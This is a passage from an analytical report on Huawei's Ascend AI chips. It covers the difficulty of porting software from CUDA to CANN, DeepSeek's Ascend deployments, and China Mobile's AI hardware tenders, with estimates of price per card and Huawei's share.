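A field study is more relevant to an ordinary buyer. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes running two models on a machine at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, with 16 Ascend 910 devices, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. Yu does not specify the chip version. The machine could have been a server with eight 910Cs, each containing two dies that software counts as separate devices, or it could have had 16 older 910Bs.

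Both models eventually worked correctly. One, which answers questions about images, matched or exceeded its reference scores. The other graded answers from 20 AI models. Its total output peaked at about four streams of requests and fell at six, as requests piled up. Yu attributes this low limit to Huawei's software but calls the measurements coarse and did not run the same jobs on Nvidia hardware.

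### Moving from CUDA to CANN

AI programs are built from operations such as multiplying two matrices or finding the largest number in a list. For each operation, an accelerator needs a small program, called a kernel, written for its design. Someone moving a model from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN must find or write a suitable Ascend kernel for each operation.

Even when an operation already exists for Ascend, it may need retuning, because a way of dividing the calculation that suits one model may be slow for the next. On Nvidia's chips, much of this division happens implicitly. *AgenticCANN* (2026) explains that on Ascend, programmers have to cut the data into blocks that fit a small on-chip memory, queue the blocks so that the chip can fetch one while working on another, and add the points at which stages wait for each other.

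Huawei engineers give different accounts of how hard it is to adapt software to Ascend. Zuo and colleagues call moving existing programs "almost friction-free", thanks to adapters for PyTorch and other common AI tools. But *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), also from Huawei, describes writing kernels by hand as slow and dependent on scarce expertise. According to *CANN Bench* (2026), which lists a Huawei engineer as its contact, new kinds of model create demand for kernels faster than people can write them. Both accounts could be true if the adapters work well for familiar models and badly for new ones.

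Yu's case supports that reading. The models used several recent techniques, and Yu had to make 12 changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend, Huawei's version of a popular program for serving models. Some of the faults caused crashes. Another corrupted the model's output when Yu split the model into two stages, which is worse than a crash because the service still appears to work. Yu also turned off features meant to speed up the models because they gave wrong results or failed.

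Debugging was difficult because many errors came from inside Huawei's compiled kernels and appeared only as numeric codes. Under sustained load, the chips sometimes stopped with memory-address errors that Yu could not trace. The workaround was a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Yu concludes that most of the total cost is engineering effort rather than hardware, but gives no working hours or salaries. Yu deliberately chose demanding models, and later software versions may have fixed some of the faults.

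AI could reduce the staff cost by writing the kernels. *CANNBot-CAKE* cites evaluations in which models produced a working Ascend kernel on the first try at most 2.1% of the time, compared with 44% to 53% for CUDA. Public examples of Ascend code are scarce, so the models had little training data for it. The evaluations used earlier models, however, and Huawei's tool lets the AI test its code and try again.

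Support for well-known models has also improved quickly. When DeepSeek released R1, only CUDA ran it properly from the first day. According to Shan and colleagues, both CUDA and CANN ran DeepSeek V4 properly from its first day in April 2026, but the software of AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, did not. A buyer who runs only popular models can now often copy published setup instructions. SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* gives instructions for eight 910C-class cards, but they require about 30 settings, several of which turn off optimizations.

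### DeepSeek's use of Ascend

DeepSeek's use of Ascend chips is the best evidence that they can handle a large public service. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950 and said the system was already serving substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In the company's figures for a two-hour period, prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

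Those speeds depend heavily on reusing cached input. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input was already in the cache, so a typical prompt had only about 2,800 new tokens to process. At full load, each card read 26,030 new tokens a second. Including cached tokens raises this to 929,600, which is 26,030 divided by the 2.8% of input that was new. According to the article's text, each answer is written at 138 tokens a second. The headline gives this as the output of one card, but a card can write many answers at once.

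DeepSeek ran this test itself, and it used the 950DT, so the figures can't be applied to the 910C. Its released code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which suggests the company wants to keep both options.

DeepSeek next plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data center in Inner Mongolia, TechNode reported, citing Bloomberg. It would use them for inference and has no current plans to train models on them, although the "DT" in the chip's name stands for "decode and training". This fits the difference between the two jobs. A serving system repeats the same few operations, which engineers can tune thoroughly, while researchers who train models keep changing the operations they use.

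Unnamed sources described the plan, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* adds that the site could start partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, and that DeepSeek is reportedly also developing its own inference chip.

### Horinger and Huawei's production limits

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, mostly from 910B and 910C chips. That is about 80 exaflops at FP16, or 500 times the Guangdong platform's 160 petaflops.

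The computing equipment at Horinger has an estimated 170 megawatts of power, or about 2.1 kilowatts per petaflop. Estimates for Nvidia's GB200 system imply about 0.7 kilowatts per petaflop, a difference of more than 100 megawatts at Horinger's scale. Epoch AI based its Horinger estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements, but also on assumptions about chip efficiency, so the estimate is not independent evidence of how inefficient the chips are.

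Epoch AI estimates the site's cost at $6.4 billion, or about $80,000 per petaflop. The Guangdong contract works out to about $137,500 per petaflop, which again suggests that it covered more than accelerators or was expensive.

Chip supply is harder to judge from overhead images. One building was structurally complete except for some cooling towers in February 2025 but did not start operating until May 2026. A chip shortage or the missing cooling towers could explain the delay. Epoch AI also cites a rack occupancy of about 76% for the surrounding district, which could reflect either a chip shortage or weak demand.

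The chips themselves provide better evidence. Shan and Patel found many versions of the Ascend 950 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. They attribute this to manufacturing, because only some of the processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, so it can sell parts it would otherwise discard. Shan and Patel give no failure rates, but a maker with plenty of good parts would have less reason to do this.

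Large customers will compete for Huawei's better chips. Epoch AI expects one of Horinger's later buildings, with room for 100,000 accelerators, to open with 950DTs in early 2028, about when DeepSeek's site might start. The Next Web reports that Chinese cloud providers have also ordered hundreds of thousands of Ascend 950s. When DeepSeek's chips are installed depends on how many Huawei can make.

### What about 205 chips can do

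The Guangdong platform's estimated 205 chips would fill about 26 servers. Their combined peak speed equals that of about 160 H200s or 1,080 H20s, but their combined memory bandwidth equals that of only about 137 H200s or 164 H20s. Memory bandwidth is the better basis for comparison if the platform is used mainly to generate answers for users.

The platform is best suited to serving models. One server with eight 910Cs can run a compressed version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, so the platform could run about 25 copies or a mixture of models. DeepSeek-R1 would also fit on one server at 8-bit precision, since it needs about 671 of the server's 1,024 gigabytes of memory.

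Huawei's test gives an optimistic upper limit. If China Mobile Guangdong divided its chips between reading prompts and writing answers in the same proportion as the test, about 128 of them would write answers. At 96 requests per chip, they could write roughly 12,300 answers at once, each at about 20 tokens a second. A real service would manage fewer because its load would vary and its software would be less carefully tuned.

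The platform could also adapt existing models to a customer's data or train small ones. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the chips averaged a third of their peak speed, the platform could train a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in about nine days. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, would need about 16 months for 10 trillion tokens. That is too slow for the system to be a practical choice for training a leading model from scratch.

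Power matters much less here than at Horinger. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the platform would draw about 270 kilowatts. A GB200 system with the same peak speed might draw 150 kilowatts less. At an assumed 0.7 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that would save about 900,000 yuan a year, or 0.6% of the contract's value. Huawei's production limits hardly matter either, because 205 chips are about 0.03% of the 910C output it planned for 2026.

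Fixing a faulty software kernel takes about as much work for 205 chips as for 160,000, so a small owner has far more work per chip unless Huawei or an integrator does it. China Mobile Guangdong could reduce that work by running a few popular models and waiting for others to publish fixes. If the platform's customers bring their own CUDA programs, someone will have to adapt each one.

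## How the contract compares with China Mobile's other orders

At 155 million yuan, the contract is an ordinary size for a Chinese data center. TMTPost's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026) counts more than 158 awards above 100 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, and the count is incomplete. China Mobile's headquarters places much larger orders, including one in autumn 2026 for 20,480 AI cards at about 11.7 billion yuan. The Guangdong contract is about 1.3% of that order by value and, with an estimated 205 chips, 1% by number of cards.

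### The orders of 2025 and 2026

Apart from the Guangdong contract, the orders in this table are headquarters purchases.

| Order | Date and stage | Quantity | Value in yuan | Winners | Chip family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 inference tender, CUDA-compatible packages | August 2025, results | Part of six packages | Over 1.7 billion | Server makers including H3C and ZTE | Kunlunxin, perhaps others |
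| 2025–26 inference tender, CANN packages | August 2025, results | Part of six packages | About 3.4 billion | Kunlun Technology, Huakun Zhenyu, Changjiang Computing | Huawei Ascend |
| Guangdong platform | February 2026, stage unclear | About 205 chips (estimate) | 155 million | China Mobile Guangdong, if "won" is right | Ascend 910C |
| AI supernodes | April 2026, candidates | 6,208 cards | 2.06 billion | Changjiang Computing and others | Huawei Ascend |
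| Hohhot expansion and supplementary purchase | August 2026, candidates, then award | 3,840 cards | About 1.29 billion | Changjiang Computing, PowerLeader, Kunlun Technology, Huakun Zhenyu | Huawei Ascend |
| New-generation supernodes, first batch | October–November 2026, candidates, then awards | 20,480 cards | 11.6–11.7 billion | Huakun Zhenyu, PowerLeader, Huaqi, Baixin, KunTai | Not named |
| New-generation supernodes, second batch | 20 November 2026, tender notice | 52,160 cards | Not disclosed | Six or seven planned | Not named |

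The April and August rounds together come to 10,048 cards and 3.35 billion yuan. Some of these cards may be going to sites other than China Mobile's data center in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, although 快科技 treats both rounds as equipment for that center. The August tender combined an expansion at Hohhot with a supplement to the 2026–27 centralized procurement, according to C114's *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (2026). 证券时报 reported the April round under the name of the centralized procurement and did not mention Hohhot.

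### Ceilings, bids and awards

The values in the table come from different stages of the tender process, so some are firmer than others. Other sums reported in the press are only ceilings, such as the 25.788 billion yuan China Telecom set for its own supernode tender.

China Mobile did not disclose a value for the second batch. The headline of C114's *52160卡、近300亿元！中国移动启动第二批新一代AI超节点集采* (2026) gives "nearly 30 billion yuan", an estimate that 证券时报 attributes to a broker, Guolian Minsheng Securities, which worked from the price of the first batch. At about 570,000 yuan a card, 52,160 cards cost 29.7 billion yuan. The estimate therefore adds no new information about prices, and it will be wrong if the second batch uses different equipment. Eastmoney's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026) has a larger number in its headline, over 55 billion yuan for the two carriers. That appears to be the broker's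 estimate plus China Telecom's ceiling, and no supplier had won any of it.

A supplier's bid can also be mistaken for the value of its award. TMTPost reported that Digital China, the parent company of the server maker KunTai, announced in November that its subsidiary had won part of the autumn order and had bid 11.666 billion yuan. The bid covered all 20,480 cards, but KunTai's share is 2,048 of them, so its part is worth about 1.17 billion yuan, a tenth of the bid.

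Tax also affects the comparison, though less. 快科技 put Changjiang Computing's share of the August round at about 621 million yuan before tax, and 证券时报 later put it at over 700 million yuan including tax. The figures agree, because adding China's 13% value-added tax to 621 million gives 702 million. Dahua's 2.63 billion yuan for 4,096 cards in the autumn order also includes tax. Without tax it is about 2.33 billion, which matches KunTai's bid to within half a percent. TechNode did not report whether the 155 million yuan includes tax. If it does, the contract is 1.2% of the autumn order instead of 1.3%.

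Sean noted that Dahua's subsidiary had not signed a contract by 11 November, more than a week after Dahua announced the win. Coverage of the other headquarters orders also reports only the candidates or the award, not a signed contract. These orders are for purchases in 2026 and 2027. Caixin says the carriers use such multi-year tenders to line up equipment for data centers they will build later.

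### Value per card

Dividing each order's value by its number of cards gives a rough price, and by this measure too the Guangdong contract looks expensive.

| Order | Yuan per card | Guangdong contract as a share of its value | Guangdong contract as a share of its cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong platform, February | 757,000 | | |
| AI supernodes, April | 332,000 | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Hohhot and supplement, August | 337,000 | 12% | 5.3% |
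| New-generation supernodes, autumn | 570,000 | 1.3% | 1.0% |

The April order is the best comparison for Guangdong because it came two months later and used the same family of chips. At April's price, 205 cards would cost 68 million yuan. That leaves 87 million, more than half of the contract, for storage, software, services and the margins of the companies involved. Ten storage sets could account for about 36 million of that, based on the ceiling in China Mobile's October storage tender, which works out to about 3.65 million yuan per set. A small buyer may also have paid more per card than a carrier ordering thousands.

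At the April price, China Mobile Guangdong could have bought about 467 cards with all 155 million yuan, for a combined 364 petaflops. This is further evidence against the 160 exaflops reported for the Guangdong platform, based this time on the same company's purchases of the same chip family.

Such comparisons are quite imprecise, even within a single tender. In the August round, Changjiang Computing and PowerLeader won one package at about 323,000 yuan a card. Kunlun Technology and Huakun Zhenyu won the other at about 369,000, or 14% more. The buyer, the date and the chip family were the same, so the second package probably included extras such as more memory, better network cards or longer support.

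The autumn order is harder to compare because it includes other equipment. Besides the cards, China Mobile asked for 448 network switches and 82 sets of storage, according to 智东西. Neither has a published price, but other tenders suggest rough costs. At the 780,000 yuan that Digital Guangxi Group listed for a Huawei AI switch, the switches would cost about 350 million yuan. At the storage tender's ceiling, the storage would cost about 300 million. Together they would make up less than 6% of the order's value.

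Without them, the autumn cards would still cost about 538,000 yuan each, 60% more than in August. The extra equipment therefore explains little of the difference unless it was far more expensive than these examples. A new generation of chips is a better explanation.

### Which chips the autumn order uses

Neither the tender notice excerpt that 智东西 reproduced nor the list of candidates names a processor. Reports that call the autumn purchase a Huawei order are therefore based on inference, though a reasonable one.

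The cards in the August round were very probably 910Cs, although 快科技 identifies them only as Ascend. The four winners got 1,920, 768, 768 and 384 cards, all multiples of 384, the number of 910C chips in Huawei's first supernode. The rules in the tender notice make a coincidence unlikely. China Mobile split one package 71.43% to 28.57%, an odd choice unless it wanted to divide seven supernodes into five and two. It also listed the 3,840 cards as 480 computing nodes, or eight cards per node, as in Huawei's system.

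The autumn order has a similar pattern. Its five shares, from 2,048 to 6,144 cards, are all multiples of 1,024. Huawei offers a supernode with 1,024 cards of its newer Ascend 950, according to a summary of research by China Merchants Securities on the trading site Webull.

This clue is weaker than it looks. The total of 20,480 equals twenty supernodes of 1,024 cards, and China Mobile divided it into shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, so each share had to be a whole number of supernodes. The five matches therefore count as only one piece of evidence. H3C, like Huawei, sells supernodes of that size, in a line that ranges from 32 to 1,024 cards, 证券时报 reported. The second batch, of 52,160, is not a multiple of 1,024.

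The winners point more clearly to Huawei. Huakun Zhenyu, PowerLeader and Baixin all have public links to Huawei's Kunpeng processors, and the first two also supplied Ascend supernodes in August. H3C and ZTE, which build servers around Kunlunxin's chips for China Mobile, are not among the winners. The order's title calls the equipment "new generation", a phrase missing from the titles of the April and August tenders.

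The price of the autumn cards is evidence against their being Ascend 950s. Xu's speeds for that chip imply about 0.5 petaflops at FP16, less than the 910C's 0.78, yet the autumn cards cost far more. If they are Ascend 950s, China Mobile is paying about 1.1 million yuan per petaflop, compared with about 430,000 in August. Peak FP16 speed is a poor guide to a chip designed for shorter number formats, and a buyer may be paying for memory and links instead, but the price doesn't confirm that the cards are Ascend 950s.

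The cards are probably from Huawei's Ascend 950 series. A server model number in the award notice or technical specification would settle the question.

### Competition among Chinese suppliers

Where China Mobile had a choice of chips in these orders, the alternatives in the records are Chinese. None of the records shows Huawei competing with Nvidia for an order.

The clearest case is the 2025–26 inference tender, which was worth over 5 billion yuan in six packages, according to the brokerage site Longport. China Mobile reserved about 3.4 billion yuan for machines that run CANN and over 1.7 billion for machines compatible with CUDA. Kunlunxin, in which Baidu owns 59%, said it had won chip orders worth over 1 billion yuan. It sells the chips to H3C, ZTE and other first-tier suppliers, which build them into servers for China Mobile, Reuters reported.

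MLex reported that Kunlun Technology, Huakun Zhenyu and Changjiang Computing, which all sell servers with Ascend processors, won a CANN package. Kunlun Technology and Kunlunxin are separate companies on opposite sides of this tender.

Reuters reported that Baidu's Kunlunxin chips, like some other Chinese accelerators, work better with CUDA programs than Huawei's Ascend chips do. A carrier that rents computing power to customers with existing CUDA programs therefore has a good reason to keep some Kunlunxin cards, even if it prefers Huawei for its own models. Baidu had also started a cluster of 30,000 Kunlunxin chips in April 2025, which was evidence that they work at scale.

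Because China Mobile divided the tender by software, Kunlunxin and Huawei did not bid against each other. They competed earlier, when China Mobile decided how much to spend on each type of server. The bidders for a CANN package all offer servers with Huawei's chips, so their prices can hardly differ. In the smaller package of the August round, 快科技 put the difference between the two winners' bids at about 580,000 yuan, or 0.14% of the package's value. Huawei presumably earns much the same whichever bidder wins.

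China Mobile has other Chinese suppliers. MLex reported that the carrier uses Biren's accelerators at the Hohhot center, so the site now getting more Ascend supernodes already had a rival's chips. Cambricon helped build the carrier's center in Harbin, in the northeast. China Telecom has also spread its purchases among suppliers. Its data center in Xining relies mainly on chips from Alibaba's T-Head, along with MetaX, Biren, Moore Threads and Enflame.

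If someone compared accelerators for the Guangdong project, the order for the 910C could therefore reflect a real preference for Huawei, but only over Chinese competitors such as these.

### Estimating Huawei's share

China Mobile does not publish a breakdown of its AI spending by chip maker, so any figure for Huawei's share has to come from the tenders. The simplest method is to add up the packages that require CANN and divide by the total.

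This gives Huawei's side about two-thirds of the 2025–26 inference tender and 100% of the April and August rounds, because 快科技 reports that both rounds consisted of Ascend equipment. But tenders for one company's product show little about China Mobile's overall mix, because it may have bought other chips separately at the same time.

The inference tender, the April and August rounds and the first autumn batch total about 20.1 billion yuan. Of this, about 6.75 billion, or 34%, is clearly for Ascend systems. If the first autumn batch also uses Ascend, the share rises to 92%. The range is wide because that batch accounts for more than half of the money and its chip has not been publicly named. The winning bidders suggest that the chip is Huawei's, so the true share for these orders is probably near the top of the range. The second batch is more than twice the size of the first and could change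 the share considerably.

Even a precise share would measure China Mobile's spending on complete machines, not Huawei's revenue. It would also leave out accelerators bought by provincial subsidiaries, capacity that China Mobile rents from others, and Huawei's general-purpose processors. These processors can be a large item. In May 2026, Changjiang Computing won over 1.9 billion yuan of orders for Arm servers, which are not AI accelerators, in a China Mobile tender, according to 证券时报. That is twelve times the value of the Guangdong contract.

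### The computing budget

China Mobile planned to spend 37.3 billion yuan on computing in 2025, according to MLex. It plans to spend nearly three times as much in 2027, more than 100 billion yuan, on seven gigawatt-scale data centers, Caixin reported. The Guangdong contract equals about 0.16% of the 2027 figure, or roughly 14 hours of spending. The 2027 budget presumably covers buildings and power equipment as well as computers, so the comparison is imperfect.

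China Mobile also plans a network of 100,000 accelerators with more than 100 exaflops as part of its expansion to 2028. The two autumn batches total 72,640 cards, almost three-quarters of that number, although the carrier may use some of them elsewhere. The Guangdong platform would supply about 0.2%.

China Mobile had 29.2 exaflops of computing capacity at the end of 2024, excluding what it rented, and aimed for more than 34 in 2025. The 92.5 exaflops in its 2025 sustainability report probably include rented capacity, because its own data centers would otherwise have grown far beyond the plan. Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) gives an official national total of 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. The Guangdong platform's corrected 160 petaflops would be about 0.006% of that.

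### From order to operation

Some articles have used a figure of 13.6% to suggest that most of China Mobile's projects are not yet running. The summary of Sean's article mentions the carrier's 2027 budget and then adds that "only 13.6% of this year's AI projects are running". Readers would naturally take this to be about China Mobile.

According to the body of the article, the figure comes from CINNO IC Research, a Chinese market research firm, and covers the whole country. CINNO counted 728.8 billion yuan of AI computing projects in the third quarter of 2026. By value, 13.6% had been delivered or were running, 71.6% were still in planning or preparation, and the remaining 14.8% were presumably under construction. The 13.6% is a share of the value of one quarter's projects and includes equipment that has been delivered but not switched on, so it does not show how much of China Mobile's hardware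 is working.

Most of CINNO's 728.8 billion yuan total was money that companies and governments intended to spend, since 521.7 billion of it belonged to projects that had not started construction. JRJ's *机构：第三季度中国智能算力中心产业投资额同比增长34.4%* (2026) presents the whole total as investment, up from 542.4 billion a year earlier. The total for this one quarter is more than a third of the 2 trillion yuan reported for the national data center program over five years.

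The delay is real, and it comes mainly from waiting for electricity. Industry sources told Shanghai Securities News, which Sean cites, that a data center hall takes four to five months to build but approval for its substation takes about 18 months. Suppliers of the autumn order have to deliver within 30 days, so a carrier that orders cards for a new site before it has a grid connection may have to store them for a year or more while newer models come out. It can avoid this by putting the cards in halls that already have power or by having them delivered in stages.

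Smaller orders are easier to fit into existing buildings. If each of the autumn cards uses about 1.3 kilowatts, as a 910C does when its share of the rest of the system is included, the first batch needs 27 megawatts and the second 68. Together that is less than a tenth of the power of a gigawatt-scale data center, but far more than a spare room in an existing building can supply. The Guangdong platform needs only about 270 kilowatts, so China Mobile Guangdong could probably have installed it in an existing data center without waiting for a new substation. With a contract signed in February, the platform could have entered service months before the much larger orders, though an acceptance record would be needed to confirm this.
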